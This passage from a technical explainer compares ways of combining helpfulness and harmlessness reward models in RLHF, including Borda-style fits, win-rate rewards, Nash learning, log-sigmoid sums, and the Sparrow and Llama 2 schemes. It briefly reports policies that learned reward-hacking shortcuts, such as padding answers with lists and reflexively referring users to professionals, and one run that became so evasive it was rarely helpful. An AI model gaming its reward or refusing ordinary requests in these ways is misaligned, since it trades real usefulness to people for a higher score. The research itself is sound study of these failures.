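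In the running example, the mix of pairs changes only the size of the gaps, but in the three-way cycle from the previous section it determines the ranking. Each response in the cycle beats the next 59.3% of the time. If all pairs are equally common, the fit gives all three responses the same score. If the data leave out the C–A pair, the fit ranks A first, B second and C third, with gaps of 0.38 between adjacent scores. Leaving out A–B puts B first, and leaving out B–C puts C first.

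The mismatch is hard to see in the training loss. In the running example, if all pairs are equally common, the lowest possible average loss is 0.425 when the model uses scores and 0.411 when it can choose each probability separately.

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) split a reward model's excess loss into two parts. One part comes from features that represent different responses identically. The other comes from preferences that no score can fit, even when the features distinguish all the responses. They show that richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second by exposing more inconsistent comparisons. The best possible fit still gets no worse, because a model with more features can reproduce the scores of a model with fewer. In their experiments, the excess loss was often lowest with an intermediate number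 of features, presumably because of limited data or imperfect training.

### The fit ranks responses by average win rate

With unlimited data and unrestricted scores, the fit ranks responses by the Borda count mentioned in the first section. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from the same distribution μ. The slope of the expected loss with respect to the score r(y) is

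μ(y) × E[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)],

where z is a random opponent from μ. At the best fit this slope is zero, so

E[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = E[P(y over z)].

The right-hand side is y's average win rate, or Borda score. The left-hand side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher average win rate always gets a higher reward. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that RLHF without a KL penalty therefore chooses the response with the highest Borda score.

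For a linear pool, the average over opponents and the average over dimensions can change places:

E[Σ wᵢPᵢ(y over z)] = Σ wᵢ E[Pᵢ(y over z)].

The fit therefore ranks responses by the weighted average of their win rates on each dimension. This ranking can differ from the ranking by summed scores, even with two equally weighted dimensions, where the pooled probability and the summed scores always favor the same response in each pair. For example, three new responses could have these scores for helpfulness and harmlessness: D = (5, 0), E = (2, 2) and F = (0, 0).

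| Pair | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| D over E | 0.953 | 0.119 | 0.536 |
| D over F | 0.993 | 0.500 | 0.747 |
| E over F | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |

D has a higher total score than E and beats it 53.6% of the time. But if all pairs are equally common, E wins 67.2% of its comparisons on average and D wins 64.1%, so the fit scores E higher by 0.10. E gains because it is better than F on both dimensions, while D is much more helpful than F but no less harmful. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for broad acceptability, which can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

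E comes first only if F makes up more than about 21% of the sampled responses. A language model that produces many slight variations of F could therefore change the order of D and E, even though nobody's opinion of either has changed. Halpern and colleagues report a remedy that weights each response by the share of the response space that lies closer to it than to any other sampled response, so near-copies split one weight between them. The developer has to choose how to measure distance between responses, and this choice affects the reward.

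The same fit happens implicitly when a developer puts labels for several dimensions into one dataset. In *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input. One of their examples is data that people labelled according to different criteria. They prove that ordinary preference learning combines the hidden contexts by Borda count.

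*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proposes a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. A wide distribution can be a sign that the labels conflict, and the developer can then train the policy to avoid responses that might score badly. If the labels record which dimension each judgment is about, it is simpler to train a separate reward model for each dimension.

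### Better on every dimension, but a lower score

If scores are unrestricted, meaning each can be set separately, a response that is better than another on every dimension always gets the higher score, because it is more likely to be preferred over any given response. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences, calls this property Pareto optimality. A real reward model, however, computes scores from features of the text, so changing one score changes others.

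*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. It proves that, for such rewards, minimising the Bradley-Terry loss or any of a wide class of other convex losses can violate Pareto optimality.

A version of their example uses two features, f₁ and f₂. Dimension 1 supplies two thirds of the labels and always prefers the response with the higher f₁ + f₂. Dimension 2 supplies the rest and always prefers the lower f₁. Three responses have the features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Dimension 1 ranks them in this order and dimension 2 in the reverse order, so the labels for every pair split two to one. The best fit separates the rewards of neighbouring responses by 0.47. The first two responses differ only in f₁, so f₁ has a weight of 0.47. The last two differ by 1 on both features, so f₂ has a weight of zero.

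We now add a near-copy of each response, including one of the third response at (−0.01, 0.02). This copy is slightly better than the original on both dimensions, but its reward is about 0.005 lower because its f₁ is lower and the fit gives f₂ no weight. The copies barely change the fitted weights, since they mostly repeat existing comparisons. The pair on which both dimensions agree has too little influence on the loss to correct this, because its two responses are almost identical.

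Averaging the scores would have avoided this violation. If the two dimensions' scores are f₁ + f₂ and −f₁, averaging them with weights 2/3 and 1/3 gives f₁/3 + 2f₂/3, which ranks the copy higher, as any sum of the scores with positive weights would. The violation comes from reducing the dimensions to pooled labels and then fitting a restricted model to those labels.

Ge and colleagues also test pairwise majority consistency, which requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the reward does too. The fitted rewards fail this test as well, even if every pair is equally common. D, E and F show a similar failure with unrestricted scores, since the pool favours D over E and the fit reverses them. Training on majority labels restores majority consistency, but they prove that every linear rule that uses only majority preferences can violate Pareto optimality. They construct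 a voting rule that satisfies both conditions, but it doesn't minimise a training loss.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, ask whether a more flexible reward model or better data would solve the problem. They treat principles such as helpfulness and low toxicity as the voters, so their results apply directly to merging dimensions. They show that more flexibility is not enough in general. For polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded parameters, they construct data for which the best fit violates Pareto optimality. They place each response to defeat a model of a particular size, so the results rule out a guarantee of Pareto optimality but do not show that violations are common.

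The positive result applies to linear rewards and depends on which comparisons are used. Suppose the differences between paired responses' feature vectors all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. Then, if at least two principles differ, the best-fitting reward satisfies Pareto optimality. With this data, the loss on each principle depends only on the length of the reward's weight vector and its angle to that principle. If the reward gets a unanimous preference wrong, the weight vector can be rotated closer to every principle at once, which lowers every loss, so the original vector can't have been the best fit.

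Both the even spread of directions and the equal lengths matter. Hollender and Kraiczy give a counterexample in which the directions are evenly spread but the lengths are unequal. Developers can equalise the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. To even out the directions, Hollender and Kraiczy suggest giving rare directions more weight or collecting more comparisons, but they do not prove how much data this would need. Perfectly even coverage is a strong requirement for a language model because its features usually have thousands of dimensions.

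Majority consistency still fails with even data. Dong and colleagues describe Hollender and Kraiczy's result as a reweighting that enforces both conditions, which overstates what they prove. It is also doubtful whether developers should want majority consistency here, because with two principles it would make the reward follow one of them completely as soon as its share of the labels passed 50%.

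### Using the win rate as the reward

Since the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by average win rate, a developer can skip the fit and use the win rate itself as the reward. The opponents come from a reference policy, usually the starting model π0:

R(y) = Σ wᵢ E[Pᵢ(y over z)], with z drawn from π0.

A pairwise probability depends on two responses, y and z, but averaging it over z gives a reward R that depends only on y. Each Pᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and so does their weighted average if the weights sum to one. R is well defined even if the pooled probabilities contain cycles. The unknown prompt constants also cancel.

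In the running example, suppose that A, B and C are the samples from the reference policy and each one competes against the other two:

| Response | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.982 | 0.741 | 0.862 |
| B | 0.259 | 0.741 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.259 | 0.018 | 0.138 |

The ranking is the same as for the Bradley-Terry fit with equally common pairs, but the gaps are much smaller. A leads B by 0.36 here, by 1.32 in the fit and by 2 in the average of the scores. Training with the same KL penalty would therefore change the policy much less. To favour A over B as strongly as the averaged scores do, the developer would have to divide β by about 5.5.

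The win rate no longer reproduces the pairwise probabilities, and it loses information about extremes. Suppose every reference response has a harmlessness score of 4. A response with a score of 0 wins 1.8% of its comparisons on harmlessness, and one with a score of −4 wins 0.03%. If harmlessness has a weight of one half, the difference in reward is less than 0.01, so a tiny gain in helpfulness can offset the step from harmful to extremely harmful. A response that already beats nearly every reference sample gains almost nothing from a higher score, which reduces the incentive to exploit errors at the top of a reward model's range but also the incentive to improve good responses.

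The ranking of responses also depends on the reference policy. Response E earns a higher reward than D against opponents like F, but a lower one when the only opponents are D and E. The ranking can therefore change if the developer updates the reference policy during training.

Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, use win rates to merge rewards for image generators. Their method, CaPO, works as follows:

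1. Generate 16 images for each of 100,000 prompts with the starting model.
2. Score every image with three models: MPS for general human preference, VQAscore for how well the image matches the prompt, and VILA for aesthetics.
3. For each scorer, convert the score differences to probabilities with σ and average each image's probability of beating the other 15.
4. Average the three win rates with equal weights.
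5. Choose one image that no other image beats on all three measures and one from the opposite end of the range.
6. Train the generator so that β times the difference in its log-probability ratios matches the difference in the two images' average win rates.

VQAscore and VILA are not Bradley-Terry models, so Lee and colleagues adjust both scores before the third step. The image generators can't compute exact log-probabilities, so the last step uses an approximation.

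On Stable Diffusion XL, the CaPO model's images beat the starting model's 61.2% of the time on MPS, 54.6% on VQAscore and 79.2% on VILA. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) with the same way of choosing pairs reached 58.1% on MPS and 78.6% on VILA. On Stable Diffusion 3 medium, CaPO's win rates were 59.0% on MPS and 55.7% on VQAscore, compared with 56.7% and 53.2% for DPO. The same scorers supplied the training signal. On GenEval, a separate test of whether images contain the requested objects, CaPO raised Stable Diffusion XL's score from 0.55 to 0.59 and Stable Diffusion 3 medium's from 0.68 to 0.71.

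A bounded reward also seemed to limit damage to the other dimensions. When the researchers trained Stable Diffusion XL only on aesthetics, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) lowered its win rate on VQAscore to 46.4%, while CaPO kept it at 49.6% and did slightly better than DPO on aesthetics.

These experiments do not show that averaging win rates is better than averaging scores. Even the baseline that Lee and colleagues call the sum of rewards adds win rates, and none of the comparisons uses standardised scores as the training target. Other choices also had large effects. When the researchers gave every noise level in the image-generation process the same weight in the loss, CaPO's results on Stable Diffusion XL fell to 56.5%, 51.8% and 70.8%, which are larger drops than CaPO's lead over Direct Preference Optimization.

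Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, offer a theoretical case for win rates. They require an evaluation of a policy to increase with the preference probability when there is only one response on each side. They also require it to weight prompts, responses and opponents by how often they occur. They prove that every evaluation meeting these conditions has the form

E[h(P(y over z))],

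where h is an increasing function. The ordinary win rate uses h(p) = p.

This result supports using some kind of win rate, but it gives no reason to prefer one merging rule over another. If h is the logit and each dimension follows Bradley-Terry, then h(Pᵢ(y over z)) is rᵢ(y) − rᵢ(z). Averaging over dimensions and opponents gives the weighted sum of scores minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Both the sum of scores and the linear pool's win rate are the kind of average Zhang and Ranganath recommend, applied to each dimension. They differ in whether a large lead on one dimension counts in full.

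Zhang and Ranganath also report that directly optimising win rates works less well in practice than the theory suggests, because training is difficult. They could predict a run's performance better from how well it optimised its objective than from which version of the objective it used. They recommend running such methods with several random seeds.

### Training a policy without a score

A fixed reference policy can become irrelevant as training proceeds, because the starting model gets easier to beat. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses other policies as opponents instead. It treats preference learning as a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and each tries to produce the preferred answer. Without a KL penalty, the solution is the von Neumann winner from the previous section, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

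For D, E and F, the solution is always D, because D beats both others in the linear pool. Adding exact copies of F doesn't change this, unlike in the Bradley-Terry fit. Halpern and colleagues warn that almost exact copies can still affect the solution.

With a KL penalty on both policies, the game has a unique solution. At that point the policy is the best reply to itself, and the formula for the ideal trained policy becomes

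π(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(P(y over π)/β).

This is the win-rate reward with π as the reference. If the starting model gives D, E and F equal probability and β is 0.1, the solution is about 57% D, 41% E and 2% F. With β = 1, F stays common enough that E becomes slightly more likely than D. The starting model's probabilities therefore still affect the solution when the penalty is strong.

To find the solution, the paper introduces Nash-MD, an algorithm that trains the policy against a geometric mixture of itself and the starting model. It proves that the algorithm's final policy converges to the solution in a simplified setting where each response's probability can be stored separately. For language models, the paper adapts the method to ordinary gradient training and tests it on text summarisation.

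The main drawback is that the developer has no fixed score to inspect. Each reward depends on the current opponent, so training has to sample from both the policy and its opponent, and a rising reward curve no longer means the policy is improving. Best-of-N sampling also needs a new rule for choosing an answer when the pairwise preferences between answers form a cycle.

Halpern and colleagues describe a guarantee for Nash learning that may justify the extra work when developers have only pooled labels. Suppose the aim is to maximise the average score, where scores range from 0 to 1 and the probability of preferring a to b is σ(η(r(a) − r(b))), with η measuring how decisive the choices are. When η is large, no method that uses only anonymous comparisons, one from each annotator, can guarantee more than about 2/η of the best possible average. Nash learning achieves this guarantee, while Bradley-Terry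 training without a KL penalty can guarantee at most about 1/η. A developer who still has the separate scores doesn't need either guarantee, because they can use the average score as the reward and maximise it directly.

Nash learning needs a model that can give a probability for any pair of responses. A general preference model does this by reading both responses together, without scoring either one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that most theoretical work instead derives probabilities from scores, which rules out cycles. A general preference model can represent cycles, but comparing 16 responses with one another takes 120 evaluations instead of 16. A developer with one reward model per dimension can avoid these pairwise evaluations. Each model scores every response once, and the pooling formula Σ wᵢσ(rᵢ(a) − rᵢ(b)) gives all the pairwise probabilities.

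Nash learning on a linear pool still averages the dimensions before looking for a winner. In the example it always chooses D, although D beats E on harmlessness only 12% of the time. Bhatia and colleagues keep the dimensions separate and aim for the target win rates described in the previous section. They call the solution the Blackwell winner. For any opponent π′, a policy π has one win rate per dimension, which together form the vector P(π, π′). The Blackwell winner minimises the largest distance to the set S of acceptable win rates:

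min over π of max over π′ of distance(P(π, π′), S).

If the target is a win rate of at least 40% on both dimensions and we measure distance by the larger of the two shortfalls, the Blackwell winner for D, E and F answers with D 54% of the time and E 46%. Its helpfulness win rate is lowest against D and its harmlessness win rate is lowest against E, at 29% in both cases. No mixture of the three responses does better, so none can meet the 40% target.

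Bhatia and colleagues show that finding the Blackwell winner for a fixed list of options is a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods can solve efficiently. Developers of language models would also have to handle an enormous space of possible responses and choose the target set, and choosing that set takes more thought than choosing weights. Bhatia and colleagues suggest both a minimum for each criterion and a set that requires at least 30% on each of two criteria and a combined total of at least 90%.

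A mixture can be a poor way to resolve a conflict between dimensions. In the example, a user still receives the more harmful response D more than half the time. Mixing may be acceptable when the choice is between a comfortable and a fast driving style, but it is hard to defend when D contains dangerous instructions.

A different way to keep the pooled probabilities is to replace the single score with several. Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a group of reward models with weights that sum to one. For every pair, the total weight of the models that prefer the first response should match the share of annotators who do. In the running example, five rankings are enough:

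| Ranking | Weight |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 48.2% |
| A, C, B | 25.0% |
| B, A, C | 25.0% |
| B, C, A | 0.9% |
| C, A, B | 0.9% |

A ranks above B in the first, second and last rankings, whose combined weight of 74.1% matches the linear pool. The other two pairs also match.

The paper proves that finding a perfect match is NP-hard even for one prompt and a finite list of responses, so no efficient method solves every case unless P equals NP. An approximate match needs fewer models. The number required for an average squared error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε and does not depend on the number of annotators. The researchers add reward models to the group one at a time, training each on the error that remains. In their experiments, the resulting groups matched the annotators' vote shares better than the best possible single reward that always votes for the response it scores higher.

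Each reward model then needs its own policy. The system can show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to the weights. The individual models don't necessarily correspond to helpfulness, harmlessness or any other known dimension, because many groups of rankings produce the same pairwise probabilities. This approach suits disagreements between people, where a minority view may deserve to appear in some answers. It suits quality criteria less well, since a user normally wants every answer to be both helpful and harmless.

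## Rewarding only responses that are good on every dimension

A weighted sum doesn't limit how much a high score on one dimension can offset a low score on another. With equal weights, one more point of helpfulness always offsets the loss of one point of harmlessness, however harmful the response already is. With weights of 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness, offsetting that loss takes four points of helpfulness, but a sufficiently helpful response can still do it.

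Letting a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another is reasonable for qualities like brevity and humour, where people accept less of one for more of the other. It is harder to defend when the low score means that the response contains dangerous instructions. Linear pooling limits how much extra helpfulness can raise the reward, but it also limits the penalty for extreme harm. Some of the rules in this section flatten the reward for high scores while keeping the full penalty for low ones, and others let a single low score cancel out high scores on all the other dimensions.

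### Deriving the log-sigmoid reward

Wang and colleagues work backwards from the policy they want. Let G = 1 mean that a response is good. The target is the starting model's own distribution of responses, restricted to the good ones. By Bayes' rule, this is

p(y | x, G=1) ∝ π0(y|x) p(G=1 | x,y).

We could sample from this target by drawing responses from the starting model and keeping only those that a judge calls good. To control how strongly training favours good responses, Wang and colleagues raise the second factor to the power 1/β:

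π_target(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) p(G=1 | x,y)^(1/β).

The KL-penalised objective with a reward u has the optimum π0(y|x) exp(u(x,y)/β). The two expressions match if

u(x,y) = log p(G=1 | x,y).

A Bradley-Terry reward model only compares responses, so it cannot give the probability that a response is good in isolation. Wang and colleagues therefore choose a reference response for each prompt and define "good" as "preferred to the reference". Under Bradley-Terry, that probability is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score, so

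u(x,y) = log σ(r(x,y) − r_ref(x)).

Both scores contain the same prompt constant, which cancels before the nonlinear step.

With several dimensions, the target is a response that is good on all of them. If the judgements on different dimensions are independent, the probability of passing every comparison is the product of the separate probabilities. Its logarithm is the merged reward:

u(x,y) = Σ log σ(rᵢ(x,y) − rᵢ_ref(x)).

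The effect on compensation comes from the shape of log σ. Its slope at a score t above the reference is σ(−t).

| Score relative to the reference | log σ | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4.02 | 0.98 |
| −2 | −2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

Well below the reference, the reward rises almost point for point with the score. Above it, the reward flattens and never exceeds zero. A response that matches the reference on helpfulness can gain at most 0.69 by becoming more helpful. Falling from the reference to 2 points below it on harmlessness lowers the reward by 1.43, which no amount of extra helpfulness can offset.

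Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two responses. The first beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both dimensions, and the second with probability 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum, because the odds multiply to 9 × 9 = 81 and 0.818 × 99 = 81. Training on the raw sum therefore leaves their relative probability unchanged. The transformed rewards are log(0.9 × 0.9) = log 0.81 and log(0.45 × 0.99) = log 0.4455, so with β = 1, training raises the probability of the first response relative to the second by a factor of 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8. With β = 0.1, the factor is that ratio to the tenth power, nearly 400.

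The transformation also matters when there is only one dimension. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Training on raw scores with β = 1 favours the second by a factor of about 10, although a reward model can barely distinguish such good responses reliably. Training on the transformed reward favours it by a factor of only 1.01.

However, dimensions still compensate for one another when scores are below their references. A response that is 4 points short on both dimensions has the same raw total as one that is 7 points short on one and 1 point short on the other, and their log-sigmoid rewards differ by only 0.28. The log-sigmoid reward is in effect a smooth version of a penalty on the total shortfall below the references.

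### When the judgements are not independent

The product formula assumes that, for a fixed prompt and response, knowing the verdict on one dimension doesn't help predict the verdict on another. This concerns only the uncertainty that remains once we know the response, so helpfulness and harmlessness can still be correlated across responses. For example, helpful responses may well be more harmful on average.

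The outputs of separate reward models are not enough to test this assumption, because they give only the probability of passing each comparison. If these probabilities are p and q, the probability of passing both can be anything from p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of p and q. In Wang and colleagues' example, this range is 0.80 to 0.90 for the balanced response and 0.44 to 0.45 for the unbalanced one. The balanced response is therefore 1.8 to 2.0 times as likely to pass both under any kind of dependence.

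The product is less reliable in other cases. A response that passes each of two comparisons with probability 0.7 has a product of 0.49, but its true chance of passing both could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. A response with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99 has a product of 0.495 and a true chance between 0.49 and 0.50. The product is nearly equal for the two responses, although either could be clearly more likely to pass both comparisons.

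Some raters are more lenient than others, which probably makes verdicts on different dimensions dependent. Suppose half the raters pass a response with probability 0.9 on each of two dimensions and the other half with probability 0.5, so each dimension's overall pass rate is 0.7. If each rater's two verdicts are independent, the chance of passing both is (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53, slightly above the product of the overall pass rates, 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

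Near-duplicate dimensions cause a larger error. Suppose one response has pass probabilities of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness, and another has 0.9 and 0.6. Each passes both with probability 0.54. If we add a thoroughness dimension on which raters always give the same verdict as on helpfulness, the true probability of passing all three is still 0.54 for both responses. But the formula gives 0.32 for the first and 0.49 for the second, because it counts helpfulness twice. Merging such dimensions into one before applying the log-sigmoid is safer.

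A developer can test the assumption by asking the same raters to judge responses against the references on every dimension, then comparing the share of responses that pass on all dimensions with the product of the shares that pass on each one. A developer can't run this test on Wang and colleagues' data, because each comparison is labeled for only one dimension.

### Choosing the reference

The reference determines where the reward flattens. If it is far above every response the model produces, all the slopes are close to 1 and the method reduces to adding raw scores. If it is too low, the reward flattens while responses are still poor. Wang and colleagues recommend a good reference that the model can reach, in a range where the reward model makes meaningful predictions.

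For harmlessness, they use variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference response. These refusals are useless as a standard for helpfulness, so for helpfulness they use the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on the same prompt. To estimate it, they sample 64 responses for each training prompt, then train one model to predict the mean score and another to predict the standard deviation. They assume that scores follow a normal distribution, so the reference is the predicted mean plus a fixed number of predicted standard deviations.

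They combine the two dimensions without weighting the terms and adjust the references instead. Raising the helpfulness reference keeps the slope on helpfulness steep up to higher scores. If helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1, moving the reference from the median to the 75th percentile raises the slope for a median response from 0.50 to 0.66. This is similar to giving helpfulness a larger weight, but the effect fades as responses improve.

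Setting the reference separately for each prompt also helps when no response can do well on both dimensions. If the starting model nearly always refuses to explain how to make a poison, its median helpfulness on that prompt is that of a refusal, so another refusal has an even chance of passing. Under a fixed helpfulness standard, every refusal would fail.

The scores must also be calibrated log-odds. A response whose true score is 1 point below the reference has a 27% chance of passing and a penalty of 1.31. If the reward model's score gaps are four times too large, the penalty becomes 4.02. Fitting a temperature to each dimension before applying the log-sigmoid corrects this.

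### The helpful-and-harmless experiment

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two T5-base models, each with 220 million parameters, as the reward models. For the policy, they fine-tuned PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google language model, on the preferred responses in the helpfulness data. They then trained it with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, for 20,000 steps at several strengths of the KL penalty. They also tested best-of-k sampling with k up to 191, which shows the effect of the reward without the difficulties of reinforcement learning.

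The first experiments trained on one dimension at a time. The transformed reward produced better results than the raw one at every distance from the starting model, according to both a larger T5-XXL reward model and a prompted PaLM-2 model. It also reduced two shortcuts. Policies trained on raw helpfulness scores often wrote lists, and policies trained on raw harmlessness scores often told the user to consult a therapist, doctor or other professional.

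The baseline for the combined task was a weighted sum of raw scores, with helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9. The best weight was 0.5 for best-of-k sampling and 0.6 for reinforcement learning. In best-of-k sampling, the log-sigmoid method used the starting model's median score as the reference for both dimensions. For reinforcement learning, it used the 75th percentile for helpfulness, to match the baseline's higher helpfulness weight. A response counted as a win if the T5-XXL evaluator scored it above the starting model's median on both dimensions.

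The log-sigmoid reward won more often than the best weighted sum in both settings. Its responses tended to score similarly on the two dimensions, while the weighted sum more often produced a high score on one and a low score on the other. The advantage appeared even close to the starting model, where there is little reward hacking, so Wang and colleagues attribute it there mainly to the requirement to do well on both dimensions. Further from the starting model, the weighted sum's win rate fell and the gap grew much wider.

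The evaluation somewhat favours the new method because it measures the kind of success that the log-sigmoid reward is designed to produce. Training on a weighted sum maximises the total, but the evaluation gives no credit for a large gain on one dimension if the other falls just short. All the judges were models, and the T5-XXL evaluator was trained on the same preference dataset as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors. The results show that the new method is better than a weighted sum at what it was designed to do, but they do not show that people prefer its responses overall.

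An ablation on the helpfulness task tested the two parts of the transformation separately. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid performed the same as the raw reward, as theory predicts, since the subtraction does not change the KL-penalised optimum. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero performed worse than the raw reward. The unknown constant in each prompt's reward makes the transformed reward flatten too early on some prompts and too late on others.

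### A valid score that no longer predicts choices

Like any single score, the log-sigmoid reward defines preference probabilities that fit the Bradley-Terry model. The implied odds that response a is preferred to response b equal a's probability of passing every comparison divided by b's.

The odds implied by the transformed reward generally don't match how people choose. For the responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, the original reward model predicts that raters prefer the second 91% of the time, while the transformed reward implies 50.2%. If the original model is accurate, the transformed reward departs from raters' preferences by design, because it measures how likely a response is to be good enough rather than how strongly people prefer it.

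The transformation preserves the ranking of responses on a single dimension, but summing the transformed rewards over several dimensions can change it. For example, if one response has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 and another has 0.45 and 0.99, the raw sum predicts that people will choose each equally often, while the transformed reward implies that they will choose the first 64.5% of the time. If people trade the dimensions off at a constant rate, the raw sum models their overall choices better. A developer might still prefer the log-sigmoid reward as a policy decision, perhaps because they think no gain in helpfulness should excuse dangerous advice.

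### Sparrow multiplied scores to rank answers but added them for training

DeepMind had used a similar product two years earlier. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, describe Sparrow, a dialogue agent with 23 rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". One reward model predicts which response people prefer, and another estimates the probability that the agent has followed each rule. To choose among eight candidate answers, Sparrow uses

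R = σ(r_pref − average r_pref) × (Π pᵢ)^(1/n),

where pᵢ is the probability of following rule i and n is the number of rules. The logarithm of this is a log-sigmoid preference term plus the average log-probability of following the rules. The reference is the average preference score on a validation set, so it is the same for every prompt.

The exponent 1/n greatly weakens the penalty for breaking a single rule. Suppose an answer is certain to follow 22 of 23 rules but has only a 1% chance of following the last one. The plain product would be 0.01, but with the exponent it is 0.82. Raising the preference factor from 0.75 to 0.92 is then enough to make up for the likely violation.

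For reinforcement learning, Glaese and colleagues instead added the preference score to the mean of the rule scores, after normalising each with a running mean and standard deviation. They also added rewards for valid and concise answers. In a sum like this, a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. They say they normalised the scores because the models' output ranges differ, but they do not compare the sum with the product.

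Training on preferences alone made people like the answers more but increased rule violations, and adding the rule rewards reduced those violations. The final agent combined reinforcement learning with reranking. When people tried to make it break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. It remained weak on several rules, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest that this was partly due to a lack of training data for those rules, and combining the rewards differently cannot make up for that.

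### Llama 2 switched between two scores

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, rewards each response using either its safety score or its helpfulness score, both of which lie between 0 and 1. It uses the safety score if the prompt is tagged as likely to elicit unsafe responses or if the response's safety score is below 0.15. Otherwise it uses the helpfulness score. It then converts the selected score to log-odds and standardises it.

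A response to an untagged prompt gains nothing from being safer once its safety score is above the threshold, but helpfulness cannot compensate for a score below it. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. The other 45% would have earned a reward based only on helpfulness if the prompt was untagged.

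The switch can also penalise an improvement. For example, two responses to an untagged prompt might both have helpfulness scores of 0.05, with safety scores of 0.14 and 0.16. The first falls below the safety threshold, so its reward is its safety score, 0.14. The second is safer and just as helpful, but its reward is its helpfulness score, 0.05. A reward that increases with every dimension, such as the log-sigmoid sum, would rank the second response higher. On tagged prompts, the rule ignores helpfulness, so a safe but unhelpful refusal is not penalised.

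### The minimum rule and the Inada-inspired reward

The simplest way to keep a high score on one dimension from making up for a low score on another is to reward each response only for its worst dimension. *Projection Optimization* (2025) places this minimum rule at one end of a family of power means that also includes the plain sum. The rule requires scores that are comparable across dimensions, and reference responses can be used to make them comparable. Mixing Preference Optimization instead raises the lowest dimension average over all responses, so it can still accept individual responses that are very poor on one dimension.

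The minimum gives no credit for improving any dimension except the worst. In the running example, responses B and C both have a minimum of 0, although B is much less harmful. The minimum also tends to come from the reward model with the largest downward error. If ten dimensions have the same true score and each model adds an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1, the minimum is on average 1.5 points too low.

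Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow a shape from economics. The Inada conditions describe a good, such as bread, that is extremely valuable to someone who has none and adds almost nothing for someone who has plenty. In the version that worked best, the transformed score is

f(r) = log(r − τ + 1) if r > τ, and f(r) = b(r − τ) if r ≤ τ.

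τ is the threshold for an acceptable score, and b sets the penalty for scores below it. The best values in their search were τ = 0 and b = 2. They transformed only the harmlessness score, then added the raw helpfulness score.

The following table compares the rules for four responses, with each score measured from its reference or threshold.

| Helpfulness, harmlessness | Sum | Log-sigmoid sum | Minimum | Inada, harmlessness only |
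|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 4 | −0.25 | 2 | 3.10 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, −2 | 4 | −2.13 | −2 | 2 |
| 10, −2 | 8 | −2.13 | −2 | 6 |

The log-sigmoid sum and the minimum both rank the two harmful responses lowest. The partial Inada reward gives the last response the highest reward, because it only doubles the penalty for harm and leaves the reward for helpfulness unlimited. Transforming both dimensions would reduce that response's reward to −1.60.

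Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small open model, on the same Anthropic data that Wang and colleagues used. They then used a larger Gemma model to compare its responses with those of a model trained on the plain sum. The win rates in the table leave out ties.

| Version | Harmlessness wins | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness wins | Helpfulness ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 2, logarithm above the threshold | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
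| b = 1, logarithm above the threshold | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| b = 2, straight line above the threshold | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

The full method made responses less harmful with no apparent loss of helpfulness. Most of the benefit came from the steeper penalty, since replacing the logarithm with a straight line changed the results only modestly.

The shape of the reward does not easily explain the middle row. With b = 1, the slope on harmlessness is never steeper than in the plain sum and is gentler above the threshold, so this reward should put less pressure on the model to be harmless. But the model became so evasive that it won only 7% of the comparisons on helpfulness. This mismatch suggests that the outcome varies a good deal between training runs.

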